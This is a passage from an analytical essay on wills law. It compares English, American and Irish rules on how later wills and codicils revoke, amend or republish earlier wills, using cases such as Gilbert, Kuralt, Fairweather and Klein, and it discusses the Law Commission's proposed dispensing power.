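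Still, the wording of the section favours Carmen. Under subsection (b), "the execution of the subsequent will" revokes the earlier one, which points to the day Curati signed. The presumption also concerns his intent, which is most naturally judged as of when he made the will. On that day Emilia was alive and he was giving her everything. A short will that leaves everything to a husband or wife is an obvious example of a complete disposition, and it would be surprising if the drafters had meant to exclude it because it had no plan for that spouse's death.

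The Perdonis would then need evidence that Curati meant to keep the 1980 will, and they had some from his wife. In June 2007, shortly before she died, Emilia told an English solicitor that she and her husband had Italian wills to cover their Italian property. She wanted a new English will that left her Italian one in force. Sales accepted that this showed she believed her 1980 will had survived the 1994 one, and that one might perhaps infer the same of her husband. He gave this evidence no weight, because an English court interprets an unambiguous will objectively. Under the Code, the court must decide whether the testator intended to replace the earlier will, so an American court could find the conversation much more useful.

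Emilia's account would probably not be enough. She was describing her own understanding thirteen years after the event, and the words her husband signed covered property everywhere. A judge could find it more likely than not that the couple had meant to keep one will for each country and still not find the evidence clear and convincing. Carmen would therefore probably receive the English estate under the Code as drafted, though the Perdonis might receive it under the Massachusetts text if that text requires only the ordinary standard of proof.

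Italian law would also have favoured Carmen. Sales heard expert evidence on it in case he was wrong about domicile, and concluded that an Italian court would have treated the 1980 will as revoked. He relied on a second ground, which the expert called functional incompatibility, in the 2009 decision of the Court of Cassation. On this view, a substitute heir is tied to a particular appointment. When Curati appointed Emilia afresh in 1994 and named no substitute, the old substitution lost its function, and the intestacy rules would apply if she died first. An Italian court could reach that result without deciding what Curati had wanted, whereas an American court would presume an intention, which the Perdonis could try to disprove.

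The English result seems the better one on these facts. The Code's presumption is most justified when a later will repeats and revises a whole plan, as Grace's does, because the testator has clearly gone through the old gifts and decided what to keep. Curati's Italian will made a single appointment, and he had a good reason to write it that had nothing to do with the Perdonis, since his 1980 will did not cover his property in Italy. Subsection (c) creates the same presumption for both wills because each makes a complete disposition, so a court can consider the difference between them only when it weighs the rebuttal evidence.

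## Gilbert and Kuralt: informal notes that amend a formal will

Pierluigi Curati plainly meant his short Italian paper to be a will. Some people leave a formal will prepared by a lawyer and a less definite note, a line or two written a few years later on whatever paper was to hand. A court must first decide whether the note changes the will, since the writer may only have been passing on information or describing a plan. If it does, the court must then decide how much of the will it changes.

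These questions arise in Kentucky and Montana because both states accept holographic wills, which need no witnesses. A few handwritten words can therefore amend a long typed document, provided the writer signed them and meant them to amend it.

### The money in Frank Gilbert's safe

In April 1976 Frank Gilbert made an eight-page typed will prepared by a lawyer. On 8 December 1978 he wrote two notes by hand, which the Court of Appeals of Kentucky reproduced in *Gilbert v. Gilbert* (1983). On the back of a business card, he told "Jim and Margaret" that he had about $50,000 in a safe and added, "See Buzz if anything happens". On the back of a pay stub, he gave Jim and Margaret $20,000, with "the Rest divided Equally" among his other living brothers and sisters. He signed and dated both notes. They were found folded together in a sealed envelope, on which he had written that he had given Jim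 and Margaret "this card which I Stated what to do".

Jim was Frank's brother James, and Margaret was James's wife. The safe belonged to Frank's employer. After Frank died in June 1979, his family could not agree on what "the Rest" covered.

His sisters and other brothers took it to mean the rest of everything he owned. They argued that the business card only gave information about some cash, while the pay stub disposed of property and was a new will that replaced the typed one entirely. James and Margaret would then get only $20,000 between them.

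James, a niece, three nephews and two people unrelated to Frank took the other side, arguing that the notes dealt only with the money in the safe. On that reading, James would keep his share under the typed will and also take half of the $20,000.

Suppose Frank owned $200,000 besides the money in the safe. On the siblings' reading, they would share $230,000 and the typed will would have no effect. On James's reading, the siblings would share only the $30,000 from the safe, and the other $200,000 would pass under the typed will.

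The trial judge agreed with James, and the appeal court upheld the decision. It first considered whether the card and the pay stub were one document or two. Each had its own signature and date, which suggests two. But they were in the same envelope and made sense when read in order, because the card identified the money and explained how to reach it, and the pay stub divided it up. The court decided that Frank had joined them in his own mind, which was all the law required. When the two are read together, "the Rest" obviously means what remains of the $50,000. The pay stub alone does not identify any property, so "the Rest" could easily mean the whole estate if the stub were read by itself.

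The court then considered how much of the typed will the note displaced. The judges thought it very unlikely that Frank meant to replace an elaborate eight-page plan with a single phrase on a pay stub. He had written no revocation clause. Kentucky courts, like the English judges who followed *Lemage*, find a revocation only where the testator clearly intended one, and then only as far as necessary. Under the typed will, the money in the safe would have been part of the residue, so the note only had to take that money out, and everything else could stand.

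The point about the pay stub is weaker than it may seem, because a state that accepts handwritten wills has to expect that some people will dispose of everything they own on a scrap of paper. Mrs Wiemer did so in California, where the court read "the rest of my property" in her handwritten will as a gift of everything left. The business card is a better reason for treating Frank's note differently, because Frank had just mentioned a particular safe and the sum in it, while Mrs Wiemer was writing about her property in general.

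The Uniform Probate Code's drafters cited the case, but the Code's presumptions would not have settled it. A court needs to know what "the Rest" means before it can tell whether the note disposes of the whole estate. An override stack has the same problem, because it would give the note priority on whatever the note covers, and the whole dispute was about what the note covered.

### Charles Kuralt's letter from hospital

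Charles Kuralt presented "On the Road" for the American television network CBS. For nearly thirty years he had a relationship with Elizabeth Shannon, whom he called Pat, and kept it secret from his wife, Petie. He supported Shannon and her three children financially. He also owned 20 acres beside the Big Hole River in Montana, with a cabin that he and Shannon had built, and about 90 adjoining acres.

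In 1989 Kuralt wrote a will by hand that left Shannon his Montana property, and he mailed her a copy. In 1994 he signed a formal will in New York that revoked all his earlier wills. It left Petie any real property he used as a residence or for holidays, along with most of the rest of his estate. Shannon learned of this will only after he died.

In April 1997 Kuralt transferred the 20 acres to Shannon. They disguised the gift as a sale, for which he secretly supplied the $80,000 purchase price, and planned to transfer the 90 acres in the same way in September. But on 18 June he fell seriously ill, went into hospital and wrote to her. After describing his symptoms, he said he would get the lawyer to come to the hospital "to be sure you inherit the rest" of his Montana property, "if it comes to that". He underlined "inherit" and enclosed two cheques, for $8,000 and $9,000. He died on 4 July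 without having a lawyer draw anything up.

Shannon claimed that the letter was a codicil to the 1994 will. Nobody disputed that it met the formal requirements, since Kuralt was of sound mind and had written and signed it himself. The parties disputed whether he meant the letter itself to give her the land. If he did, she would receive the 90 acres; otherwise, they would pass under the 1994 will, mainly or entirely to Petie.

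The Estate, represented by Petie, argued that Kuralt had only announced a will he intended to make. Shannon's testimony gave this argument some support, because she had said Kuralt meant to sell her the land, not leave it to her in a will. In 1998 the trial judge agreed with the Estate and decided the case without a full trial.

The Supreme Court of Montana reversed that ruling in *In re the Estate of Kuralt* (1999). The majority thought the letter was unclear enough to need a trial, citing the word "inherit" and Kuralt's grave illness. One judge dissented, arguing that Kuralt had plainly said a lawyer would come and that Shannon would inherit under a document "thereafter to be executed". The judge called this a wish, and said the evidence for treating the letter as a codicil had to be clear and convincing.

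After a further hearing, the trial judge found for Shannon. The Estate appealed, arguing in part that Kuralt's 1994 will showed he had changed his mind since 1989. The Supreme Court upheld the finding in December 2000 in a second decision, also called *In re the Estate of Kuralt* (2000). It relied on the long relationship, the earlier gift of the cabin, the plan to transfer the rest and the underlined "inherit". It also noted that Kuralt was close to death and reluctant to consult a lawyer because he wanted to keep the relationship secret.

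That last point complicates the argument for both sides. If Kuralt was reluctant to involve a lawyer, he may have suspected that the letter was all Shannon would ever get. Yet he wrote that he would bring in a lawyer, and the most obvious reason is that he thought one was still needed. He also told her he had "high hopes for recovery", which makes it harder to believe he wrote the letter expecting to die.

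The phrase "if it comes to that" is also ambiguous. It could refer to his death, in which case it adds little, since every gift by will depends on the testator dying. It could also mean that he would call the lawyer only if he got worse, which would make the letter look much more like a plan.

The dissenting judge's reading of the sentence in the letter seems better. But by 2000 the Supreme Court was treating Kuralt's intention as a question of fact. It asked whether substantial evidence supported the trial judge's answer and whether that answer was clearly wrong, rather than choosing between two readings of the letter itself. The decision is therefore weaker authority than it may first appear for treating a promise to call a lawyer as a gift.

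The Estate argued that a codicil must refer to an earlier will or be a valid will itself. The court held that the letter was a codicil because it met the requirements for a handwritten will and gave away one property rather than the whole estate. The rest of the 1994 will therefore stood.

### Telling a gift from a plan

Both cases depend on whether the writer intended the note itself to change the will or expected to make the change later, by some other act.

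Verb tense is a poor guide to whether a note makes a gift or only plans one, because every will concerns the future. "Anna will have the piano when I die" can be a gift. "I'll ask my solicitor to put Anna down for the piano" is more naturally a plan, because the writer still has something to do. Notes that contain both are harder to interpret, such as "I want Anna to have the piano. I'll get the will changed when I'm back from Leeds." If the writer dies in Leeds, the first sentence supports Anna's claim, but the second weakens it by suggesting that the writer meant to make the gift later.

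Similarly, it matters whether somebody tells an AI assistant that they are changing a standing instruction or only thinking of changing it.

Montana judges look first at the writing. If it leaves the writer's intention unclear, they consider the circumstances in which the person wrote it. A state statute also lets them hear outside evidence of intention in any dispute over a will, even when the wording is clear. But the state Supreme Court held in 1999 that outside evidence can never "manufacture" an intention if the document contains no sign that the writer meant to dispose of property at death. The majority found that the word "inherit" was enough of a sign to let Shannon's evidence in.

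The Kentucky judges relied on much less evidence. They declined to consider any testimony that might violate the state's Dead Man's Statute, which restricts what interested witnesses can say about their dealings with someone who has died. That left them with the words on the notes, the typed will and how the notes were found in the envelope.

Frank's envelope is good evidence that he had finished. He wrote that he had "Stated what to do" and had given the card to the people who would need it. He didn't mention a lawyer or a further document. The siblings had some reason to call the card "merely informational", because on its own it gives nobody anything, but the pay stub completes it.

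Much of Shannon's evidence, including the earlier gift, the cheques and the long relationship, strongly suggests that Kuralt wanted her to have the land. But he would have wanted that whether he was making the gift or only planning to make it, so evidence of affection does little to show which he was doing. The planned September sale can even support the Estate's case, because it suggests that Kuralt expected to complete the transfer through a separate transaction.

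His 1989 will also makes Shannon's case harder. In it he wrote that, in the event of his death, "I bequeath" the property to her, so he knew how to make a gift in his own handwriting. In 1997 he wrote about a lawyer's visit instead. Shannon could fairly reply that a frightened man writing to someone he loved would hardly bother with the language of a will, and a judge who had heard the witnesses might well accept that.

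### The Law Commission's proposed dispensing power

An English court would not have had to decide either question, because Frank's notes and Kuralt's letter had no witnesses and so could not have amended a will under the *Wills Act 1837*. Frank's $50,000 would have passed under the residue clause of his typed will, even though nobody doubted that he had written the notes.

In May 2025 the Law Commission recommended a "dispensing power", which would let a court give effect to a will that does not meet the formal requirements. The court could consider any record the testator made, including electronic documents and video or sound recordings. It could also treat several documents together as one valid will, such as notes on a business card and a pay stub.

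Clause 10 of the Law Commission's draft bill requires the court to be satisfied that the will demonstrated the dead person's testamentary intentions when they made it and continued to do so until they died. A will that is "not contained in a document" falls outside the court's power, so unrecorded bedside remarks would not qualify.

The second condition makes an informal note less secure than a witnessed will, which stays in force until the testator revokes it by a recognised method, even if they tell friends they no longer agree with it. Suppose Frank had told Buzz in March 1979 that he no longer wanted Jim and Margaret to have the $20,000. A witnessed codicil would still give them the money. But if the notes depended on clause 10, the conversation could defeat the gift, because the court might not be satisfied that the notes still reflected what Frank wanted when he died.

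The power would also cover changes and revocations. If a testator crossed out "£10,000" on the will and wrote "£5,000" above it without witnesses, a court could give effect to the new figure. It could also accept an unwitnessed document as revoking the will, but only if the document "expressly demonstrates" the intention to revoke. An email reading "I revoke my will" could be enough, but "I'm thinking of starting again with my will" should not be.

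These provisions excuse a failure of form, but a court would still have to find the intention. Frank's notes would be strong candidates, because their defect was a lack of witnesses. In England, as in Montana, a judge would have to decide whether the promise to call a lawyer in Kuralt's letter "demonstrated" his testamentary intentions or only his hopes. Clause 10 requires the court to be "satisfied" and does not mention the clear and convincing evidence that the dissenting judge in Montana wanted.

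### The government's response

The UK government has not decided whether to adopt the dispensing power. On 16 May 2025, the day the Law Commission published its report, ministers said in a one-page statement that the power was among several "significant and wide ranging" reforms that deserved detailed consideration. They also accepted that the current law was outdated.

Under an agreed protocol, ministers owed the Commission an interim response by 16 November 2025 and a full one by 16 May 2026. According to the National Law Review's *One Year and Counting* (2026), the one-page statement was still the government's entire published position on the report in late September 2026. In February, the Ministry of Justice had mentioned the reforms in a general report on how it was implementing the Commission's work, and promised that any change would not compromise "existing freedoms or safeguards".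 On 30 June, the minister responsible, Sarah Sackman, told the House of Commons that the government was taking its time and would respond "in due course", according to Hansard's *Modernising Wills* (2026).

On 29 October 2026 Lord Foster of Bath, who chairs the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, wrote to Sackman to complain, asking when the full response would appear and why it had taken so long. *Peers pressure government over electronic wills inaction* (Rose, 2026) quotes his view that "the course is now due". According to Macfarlanes' *The Justice And Home Affairs Committee Calls Out The Government Delays* (2026), his letter concentrated on electronic wills and the delay, so it put little pressure on ministers to give their views on the dispensing power.

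### Would the power invite litigation?

The main objection to a dispensing power is that it would encourage people to sue. England's Law Reform Committee rejected the idea for this reason in 1980, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Law reform body proposes giving courts 'dispensing powers' in will disputes*. A strict rule at least makes it easy to advise the family. If nobody witnessed the note, it has no effect, and they can distribute the estate under the will.

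A dispensing power would make the advice less certain. In *Moving towards a modern Wills Act*, the law firm Howard Kennedy expects arguments about whether an informal document was a final will, a draft or an expression of wishes. Shannon's case gives some idea of the burden of such a dispute. She began her claim in September 1997, asked for an early trial because she was short of money, and waited until December 2000 for a final decision on essentially one sentence in a letter.

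The Law Commission accepts that the power could create some uncertainty, particularly while judges work out its limits. It thinks the benefits justify this, and understands that similar powers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand have not led to a disproportionate increase in litigation. But an executor who finds an unsigned message about a legacy on the testator's phone could still face a difficult choice about whether to hold back the money while a relative applies to court.

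Howard Kennedy notes that the recommendations would confine the power to exceptional circumstances. That limit would discourage weak claims, but clause 10 doesn't state it, so a relative reading the clause would see only the two conditions about the testator's intentions.

The benefits are hard to measure as well. Brook's *To Dispense or Not to Dispense?* observes that it is not known how many wills fail because they do not comply with the formalities. If there are many notes like Frank's, the present rule keeps many clear decisions from taking effect because the notes lack two signatures. If most of the papers before the courts were more like Kuralt's, judges would spend much of their time deciding whether the writer had made a decision.

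## Re Hardyman and Estate of Klein: how a codicil gives an old will a new date

A codicil that only replaces an executor can also change who inherits, because it gives the whole will a new date. Under section 34 of the *Wills Act 1837*, a will republished by codicil counts as made on the day of the codicil. To republish a will, the testator can use a phrase such as "I confirm my will in other respects", without copying the will out again or using the word "republish".

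The Act applied only to wills made from 1838 onwards, but section 34 brought an older will under it if the maker later confirmed the will. *Wilson v Eden*, on the legal database vLex, gives an early example. A landowner had left his estate in County Durham to trustees, and in 1841 he signed a codicil that appointed another executor and confirmed the will. The new date brought the will under section 26, so the trustees took his leasehold property in the county as well as his freehold land.

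Judges later stated the rule more broadly. The Privy Council, which heard final appeals from much of the British Empire, said in 1931 that confirming a will by codicil has the same effect as making a new will on the codicil's date, with the old gifts and the codicil's changes. In *Fairweather v Fairweather* (1944), several judges of the High Court of Australia relied on that statement but disagreed about how far it went. Florida Statutes' *Republication of wills by codicil* (2018) provides that executing a codicil that refers to a previous will republishes that will as modified by the codicil.

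### A wife, a lease and a widow's income

A will's date can decide who "my present gardener" is, but it usually matters less for descriptions of property. Under section 24 of the 1837 Act, a will describes the testator's property as it stands just before death, unless the will shows a contrary intention. "All my land" therefore includes a field the testator bought after making the will, though a word such as "present" may show that the testator meant an earlier date. The section doesn't apply to descriptions of people.

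Suppose a testator makes a will in 2010 that leaves £5,000 to "my cousin Edward's wife". Edward is then married to Margaret, who dies in 2014. In 2015 the testator signs a codicil that changes the executor and confirms the rest of the will. Edward marries Helen in 2017, and the testator dies in 2020.

If the executor reads the words as of 2010, they describe Margaret. She died before the testator, so the gift fails and the £5,000 goes into the residue. If the executor reads them as of 2015, when Edward had no wife, they can't describe Margaret. They can take effect only as a gift to a woman he might marry later, so Helen receives the £5,000.

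Helen's claim relies on the rule that a confirmed gift operates as if its words had been in the codicil. Counsel in the Australian case cited the English decision *In re Hardyman* (1925) as one of the authorities for that rule. The weakness of Helen's claim is that in 2015 the testator may have been thinking only about the executor. She may have known that Margaret was dead and deliberately left the gift in place for a future wife, or she may have forgotten about the gift.

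*In re Reeves* (1928) is easier to accept. A testator left someone his "present" leasehold interest in a property. The lease expired, he took a new lease of the same property, and he then signed a codicil confirming his will. If the will were read as of its original date, "present" would mean the expired lease, and the beneficiary would get nothing. The court read it as of the codicil's date and held that the beneficiary took the new lease. Chief Justice Latham of the High Court of Australia pointed out that the testator still had the same kind of interest in the same property.

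The new date can also cost a beneficiary money. *Grealey v Sampson* (1917), in the Chancery Division (Ireland), concerned George Sampson, whose 1878 will left land at Clontra for the benefit of his son Charles. The will allowed Charles to provide a jointure, an income for a widow, of up to £200 a year for any wife he should marry. Charles married Ellen McDermott in October 1880. Six months later George signed a codicil giving Ellen a jointure of £200 a year out of the same land. Charles then used his power under the will to give her £200, which he said was in addition to the codicil's jointure.

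Charles died in 1886 and Ellen in 1915, and her executors asked whether she had been entitled to both jointures. At £200 a year for twenty-nine years, the second would have come to about £5,800. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held that she was entitled to only one.

Two of the three appeal judges relied on republication and read the will as if it had been made in April 1881. Charles was already married to Ellen by then, so a power to provide for a wife he "should marry" would most naturally refer to a later wife.

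At the trial, Mr Justice Barton did not want to rest his decision only on the new date because, he said, a codicil brings a will forward "with all its words including its date", so words about the future can keep their original meaning. He preferred to read the will and codicil together in light of the marriage and the income from the land. Clontra brought in about £287 a year, and George's own widow had first claim on £100 of it. That left less than £200 for Ellen, so George could hardly have meant her to have £400.

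Barton's argument is more persuasive because it concerns what George knew about his own land, while the appeal judges' argument depends on the tense of one phrase. But the third appeal judge, who also allowed Ellen only one jointure, thought the court shouldn't have looked at evidence of the estate's value.

### When courts decline to use the new date

Re-dating is easiest to justify if people who sign codicils have reread their wills. In *In re Tredgold* (1943), Mr Justice Simonds assumed that a testator making a codicil reviewed the whole will and decided, clause by clause, what to change and what to keep. But in *Powys v Mansfield* (1837), Lord Cottenham had thought it likely that the testator was thinking only about the codicil's purpose, and that someone had added the confirming clause as a matter of routine.

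Cottenham's description probably fits a testator who asks a solicitor to replace a dead executor, while Simonds's fits one who goes through the will with a pencil. Both codicils may contain the same confirming clause, so a court can't tell from the clause alone which description applies.

This is a good reason to treat the rule as a presumption. In the Irish case *Re Moore* (1907), the judge called republication "a useful and flexible instrument for effectuating a testator's intentions" and denied that it was a rigid formula. Three years later, in *In re Park*, Mr Justice Parker warned that treating a will as made on the codicil's date for every purpose would lead to "extraordinary results".

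A change in the law between the two dates could produce one of these results. For example, a new statute might cancel charitable gifts in any will made less than six months before death. A woman's will of 2010 leaves £10,000 to a hospital, and a month before she dies she signs a codicil that changes her executor and confirms everything else. If the will takes the new date for every purpose, the statute cancels the gift even though she has just confirmed it. In *Berkeley v Berkeley* (1946), one of the House of Lords judges described an exception for a charitable gift that the testator obviously meant to take effect and that re-dating would defeat.

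The Countess of Berkeley, whose annuity was at issue in that case, wanted it to take the later date. A wartime tax statute reduced certain tax-free payments to twenty twenty-ninths of the stated amount, or about £690 for every £1,000, if the provision for them was made before 3 September 1939. In December 1938 her husband had signed a codicil giving her a tax-free annuity that would bring her income up to £5,000 a year, and he confirmed it in another codicil in September 1940. Her counsel argued that the provision should count as made in 1940. The House of Lords restored the trial judge's order that the reduction did not apply. But counsel had made three other arguments, including that nobody "makes" a provision in a will until they die, so her success does not by itself show that the new date decided the case.

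### The house that Walter Fairweather had already sold

*Fairweather* tested whether confirming a will can bring back a gift that the testator has undone in the meantime.

In October 1927 Walter Fairweather made a will that left his son Roy a house in Sydney called Birrell Court, subject to a £1,000 mortgage, and forgave the debts of his other two sons. Fourteen months later he contracted to sell the house to Roy for £1,500, payable in monthly instalments with interest. He signed a codicil in 1929 to replace an executor and another in 1936 to change some other gifts. Both codicils confirmed the will, and neither mentioned Birrell Court. When Walter died in 1941, Roy had fallen behind and owed about £1,705.

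Without the codicils, Roy would clearly have had to pay. If a testator leaves someone a house and later contracts to sell it, the gift fails, which lawyers call ademption. But if the contract comes before the will, courts assume the testator must have meant to give something, and the beneficiary is entitled to the sale money. Roy argued that the codicils had moved his father's gift from before the sale to after it. If so, he could take the house with its £1,000 mortgage and never pay the £1,705.

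Four of the five judges rejected this. Three of them held that the sale had taken the gift out of the will before Walter signed either codicil. Latham wrote that a codicil republishes "only so much of the will as still represents the will of the testator". He added that Walter could easily have forgiven Roy's debt, as he had his other sons' debts, but had left the contract in place.

Mr Justice Williams agreed with the result but thought the majority's reasoning could produce an odd outcome. He asked what would have happened if Walter and Roy had cancelled the sale. Walter would have owned the house again when he died, and without a codicil it would have gone to Roy under the will. But on the majority's reasoning, if his father had signed a codicil to change an executor while the contract was running, it would have republished a will that no longer contained the gift, and Roy would have lost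 the house.

Williams preferred to say that the gift had stayed in the will and the codicils had confirmed it, but still as a gift of land subject to a mortgage. Walter had no such land left to give, and nothing showed that he wanted to give Roy the sale money instead. This explanation seems better because it reaches the same result without letting a codicil defeat a gift it was not meant to affect.

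Mr Justice Starke dissented. By 1936 Walter knew he had sold the house, and Starke thought that if Walter confirmed the gift anyway, he must have meant to leave Roy whatever interest he still had in it.

An Irish court had accepted something close to this in *Steele v Steele (No. 2)* (1915), available on vLex. A landlord left his estates to a series of relatives in 1899, agreed in January 1906 to sell them to his tenants, and signed a codicil in February. The court held that the codicil republished the will and passed the purchase money to the people who would have received the land. Counsel opposing Roy described a 1913 decision with the same name as a case about a conditional contract or an option, whereas Walter had made a firm sale. A simpler difference is that the landlord's tenants still had to pay somebody, while a gift of the purchase money to Roy would have released him from a bargain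 he had made with his father.

The same limit protects earlier codicils. Suppose a will gives Anna £10,000, a first codicil revokes her gift, and a second codicil changes the executor and confirms "my will". Latham cited old authority that Anna still gets nothing, because the second codicil confirms the will as the first codicil had amended it. If it republished the will as first signed, she would get her £10,000 back. In effect, the new date applies to the amended will, even though no single document sets out the amended text.

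### Three instruments in the Estate of Klein

In the Estate of Klein, the New York Surrogate's Court (1941) had to decide what happens when a codicil amends one will and a second complete will lies between them. The testatrix had signed three papers in a little over five months:

| Date | Paper | Who drew it up | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1940 | Will | Her first lawyer | Included $500 for her nephew, Robert Gerecht, and named him as an executor |
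| 27 February 1941 | Will | A different lawyer | Disposed of the whole estate |
| 8 April 1941 | Codicil to the will "dated October 31, 1940" | Her first lawyer | Cancelled Gerecht's $500 and his appointment as executor |

Someone asked to find the last complete statement of her wishes would probably choose the February will and apply the codicil to it. One side proposed this as an alternative. An override stack would give the same result, since the codicil deals only with Gerecht and the next layer down is the February will.

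Surrogate Foley, the probate judge, rejected it. He admitted the October will and the codicil to probate and refused the February will. In his view, the codicil had revoked the will in between by republishing the earlier one, although the codicil contained no revocation clause and didn't mention the February will.

He followed *Matter of Campbell*, a decision of the state's highest court with almost identical facts. Ellen Campbell made one will in 1897 and another in 1899, and in December 1900 she signed a codicil to the will dated 6 July 1897. The court reasoned that the codicil and the will it identified together expressed her final intentions. They therefore revoked any other will made before the codicil, without her having to say so.

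A codicil can refer to the wrong will by mistake. The lawyer who drew up the April codicil had also drawn up the October will and did not know that the February will existed, so he couldn't have asked his client whether she wanted to abandon it. A lawyer in that position will naturally describe the will he drew up as the client's last will, and the client may sign without noticing the date.

But the evidence included more than a date. The lawyer had the October will in front of him and discussed it with her. The codicil changed two things in it and gave a reason for cancelling the nephew's legacy. She had signed the February will only forty days earlier, and Foley found that she was of sound mind and under no undue influence. It would be strange for her to spend a meeting revising the October will if she wanted the February one to govern.

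Applying the codicil to the February will would also have attached her changes to a text she had not been discussing. If that will gave Gerecht nothing, for example, cancelling his $500 would have been pointless.

Reading the instruments together does not solve the problem either, because the dispute was about which of them were in force. The codicil settled that by identifying the will it belonged to, so the February will, which was an alternative to that will, lost its effect. But a codicil made between a will and its confirmation normally survives, because it is one of the changes that make up "my will".

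Foley's solution is still rather blunt. Suppose the February will had left $1,000 to a friend whom the October will did not mention. An executor could pay the friend and still carry out the October will, so a judge following *Lemage* would hesitate to cancel the gift. Under *Campbell*, the whole February will is revoked, and the friend gets nothing.

Mr Justice Barnard, of England's Probate, Divorce and Admiralty Division, reached a less drastic result in *In the Estate of Mardon* (1944). He held that a codicil had revived an old will except for two clauses, and he admitted the partly revived will, the codicil and the later will to probate together. Three documents are harder for an executor to work with, but this approach doesn't require assuming that a person who returns to an earlier plan gave up everything in the later one.

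### How clearly must the codicil point to the old will?

By April 1941 the October will was arguably no longer in force, since its maker had signed a complete will in February. The codicil therefore had to revive the October will, meaning bring it back into force, rather than just give a valid will a new date.

According to the judge in *Brennan v O'Donnell*, an Irish case on vLex, executing a codicil was enough at common law to revive a revoked will, because the codicil itself affirmed the will. Section 22 of England's *Wills Act 1837* made the rule stricter by requiring the codicil to show "an intention to revive" the old will. Ireland's 1965 statute repeats the requirement.

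It is unclear what this intention involves. People who forget that they have revoked a will and sign a codicil to it think they are amending a will still in force, not reviving one. If section 22 required them to know about the revocation, most codicils that refer to an old will by mistake could not revive it. If it requires only that they want the old will to take effect, there is a strong case that a codicil like the one in Klein revives it, since that codicil identified the will by date and its changes made sense only as changes to that will.

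A date on its own is weaker evidence. A typist can copy it from an old file, and a testator is less likely to notice a wrong date than a wrong legacy.

What a testator told their solicitor can help show which will a codicil refers to. In a judgment published by The National Archives, one side argued that Mrs Jaques's second codicil had revived her first will and its codicil. Her solicitor's note of their meeting recorded that she thought she had been rather mean to her daughter and wanted to raise the daughter's share from £100,000 to £250,000. The judge did not think he strictly needed the note, but he observed that the conversation had been about the first will. The figure a client wants to change is better evidence of which will she means than a date in the heading.

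Section 22 also limits how much of a revoked will is revived. Suppose a testator revokes Anna's £10,000 gift by codicil and later revokes the whole will. If he then revives the will by another codicil, Anna does not get the £10,000 unless he shows that he intends to restore her gift. Parliament seems to have assumed, as Latham did in *Fairweather*, that someone who revives an old will means the version that was last in force.

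### A will that no longer existed

A codicil can correctly identify an old will and still fail to revive it. Lexplug's *In re the Estate of Poorman* summarises a 1960 New York decision about a woman who made a will in May 1950 leaving everything to her husband. If he died first, her mother and mother-in-law would each take half. In October 1953 she made a second will, which also favoured her husband but contained different legacies and a different division between the two mothers if he died before her. She destroyed the 1950 will when she signed the new one.

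In a codicil signed in April 1957, she described the document as the first codicil to her will "dated May 10th, 1950" and ratified that will in all other respects.

On the wording alone, the case for revival was as strong as in Klein. But Surrogate Cox pointed out that the earlier court had spoken of a codicil taking up a will that was "existent" and complete. The 1950 will had ceased to exist, so the codicil could not revive it. Without that revival, he had no basis for inferring that she had abandoned the 1953 will, so he treated that will and the codicil as the effective instruments.

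The answer made little practical difference, because her husband survived her and would inherit everything under any combination of the papers. If he had died first, the court would have had to apply a codicil written for the 1950 will to a will that divided the estate differently.

The ruling protects against fraud, since a dishonest relative could otherwise describe a missing will however they liked. That danger seems slight here, because the court knew what the 1950 will had said. The drawback is that the ruling attached the woman's 1957 codicil to a will it did not mention. Still, a rule that depends on whether a paper exists is much easier to apply than one that depends on how well people remember it.

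### The typed sheet in Johnson v. Johnson

The papers in Klein had all met the formal requirements when their maker signed them. In *Johnson v. Johnson* (1955), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held that a handwritten addition gave effect to a text that had never been a valid will.

Levin (1955), in *Holographic Codicils Incorporating by Reference and Republishing Invalid Non-Holographic Documents*, described the case and criticised the decision. A man typed a long list of gifts on a single sheet of paper. He didn't sign or date the typed part, and nobody witnessed it. At the bottom he wrote by hand, "To my brother James I give Ten Dollars only." He added that "This will shall be complete" unless he later changed it, and he signed and dated the handwriting.

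Oklahoma accepted handwritten wills without witnesses, but the typed gifts did not qualify. The court upheld the whole sheet by five votes to three. It treated the typing as an earlier will and the handwriting as a valid codicil that incorporated the typed part and republished it as of the codicil's date. The majority relied on the general rule that a properly executed codicil can cure defects in how an earlier will was executed. According to Levin, England and twenty-two American states accepted a version of that rule.

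Levin objected that a codicil cannot republish something that "never had life". Republication gives a new date to a will that was once validly executed. The typed gifts never had been, so there was nothing to re-date. The handwriting could save them only through a separate doctrine, incorporation by reference, which lets a valid will adopt the contents of another document. The will must identify the document, refer to it as already existing and show that the testator intends it to be part of the will. Someone must also prove that the document offered to the court is the one the testator meant.

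The handwriting arguably met those conditions, since "this will" on a single sheet could hardly refer to anything else. Levin's second objection is therefore more serious. A handwritten will is valid without witnesses because the testator wrote all of it, and the handwriting is evidence that the words are theirs. If a few handwritten lines can bring in a page of typing, that evidence doesn't cover the typed words.

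State courts disagreed about whether a handwritten codicil could rescue an invalid formal will. In *In re Soher's Estate* (1889), the California court allowed it, reasoning that the older document did not physically become part of the handwritten one. Mississippi and Kentucky took the opposite view. In *Scott v. Gastright* (1947), a Kentucky woman had signed a note saying that the will she had dictated to her lawyer, but not signed, was her last will "and as I wish it". Her intention was clear, but the court refused to admit either paper because the two together were neither witnessed nor entirely in her handwriting. Frank Gilbert's notes, also in Kentucky, avoided this problem because his typed will was already valid and the notes only had to amend it.

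Levin preferred the Kentucky rule because witnesses, or an entirely handwritten text, give some assurance that the testator knew and accepted what the document said. That assurance matters most when the typed document is a separate paper that somebody else could have prepared or replaced. It matters less in Johnson's case, where the signature was on the same sheet as the gifts, though someone could still have typed another line into a gap.

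The court's use of the word "codicil" is also questionable. A man who writes "This will shall be complete" at the foot of an unsigned page seems to be finishing his first will, not amending an earlier one. If so, there was only one document, and it failed to meet the statute's requirements because it was partly typed and had no witnesses.

The majority's result may nonetheless have been closer to what Johnson wanted. If the typed gifts had failed, the handwriting would have given away only ten dollars, and the rest of his estate would have passed by intestacy. His brother James could then have claimed a share if he was among the next of kin entitled to inherit, even though Johnson had written that James was to have ten dollars "only".

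## Goods of Hodgkinson: what happens when the later instrument is itself revoked

A testator can revive an old will by naming it in a codicil, but many people would simply tear up the will that replaced it. *Revocation of a will*, a thread on an English forum for trust practitioners, concerns a client who had made one will while his wife was alive and a slightly different one after she died. He hoped to return to the first by destroying the second. The practitioners who replied warned that this would usually leave him intestate.

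The client assumed that revoking his later will would restore the terms it had replaced, as removing a software override restores the earlier setting. Under English law, revoking the later will does not by itself revive the earlier one, or even a single gift in it that the later will had revoked.

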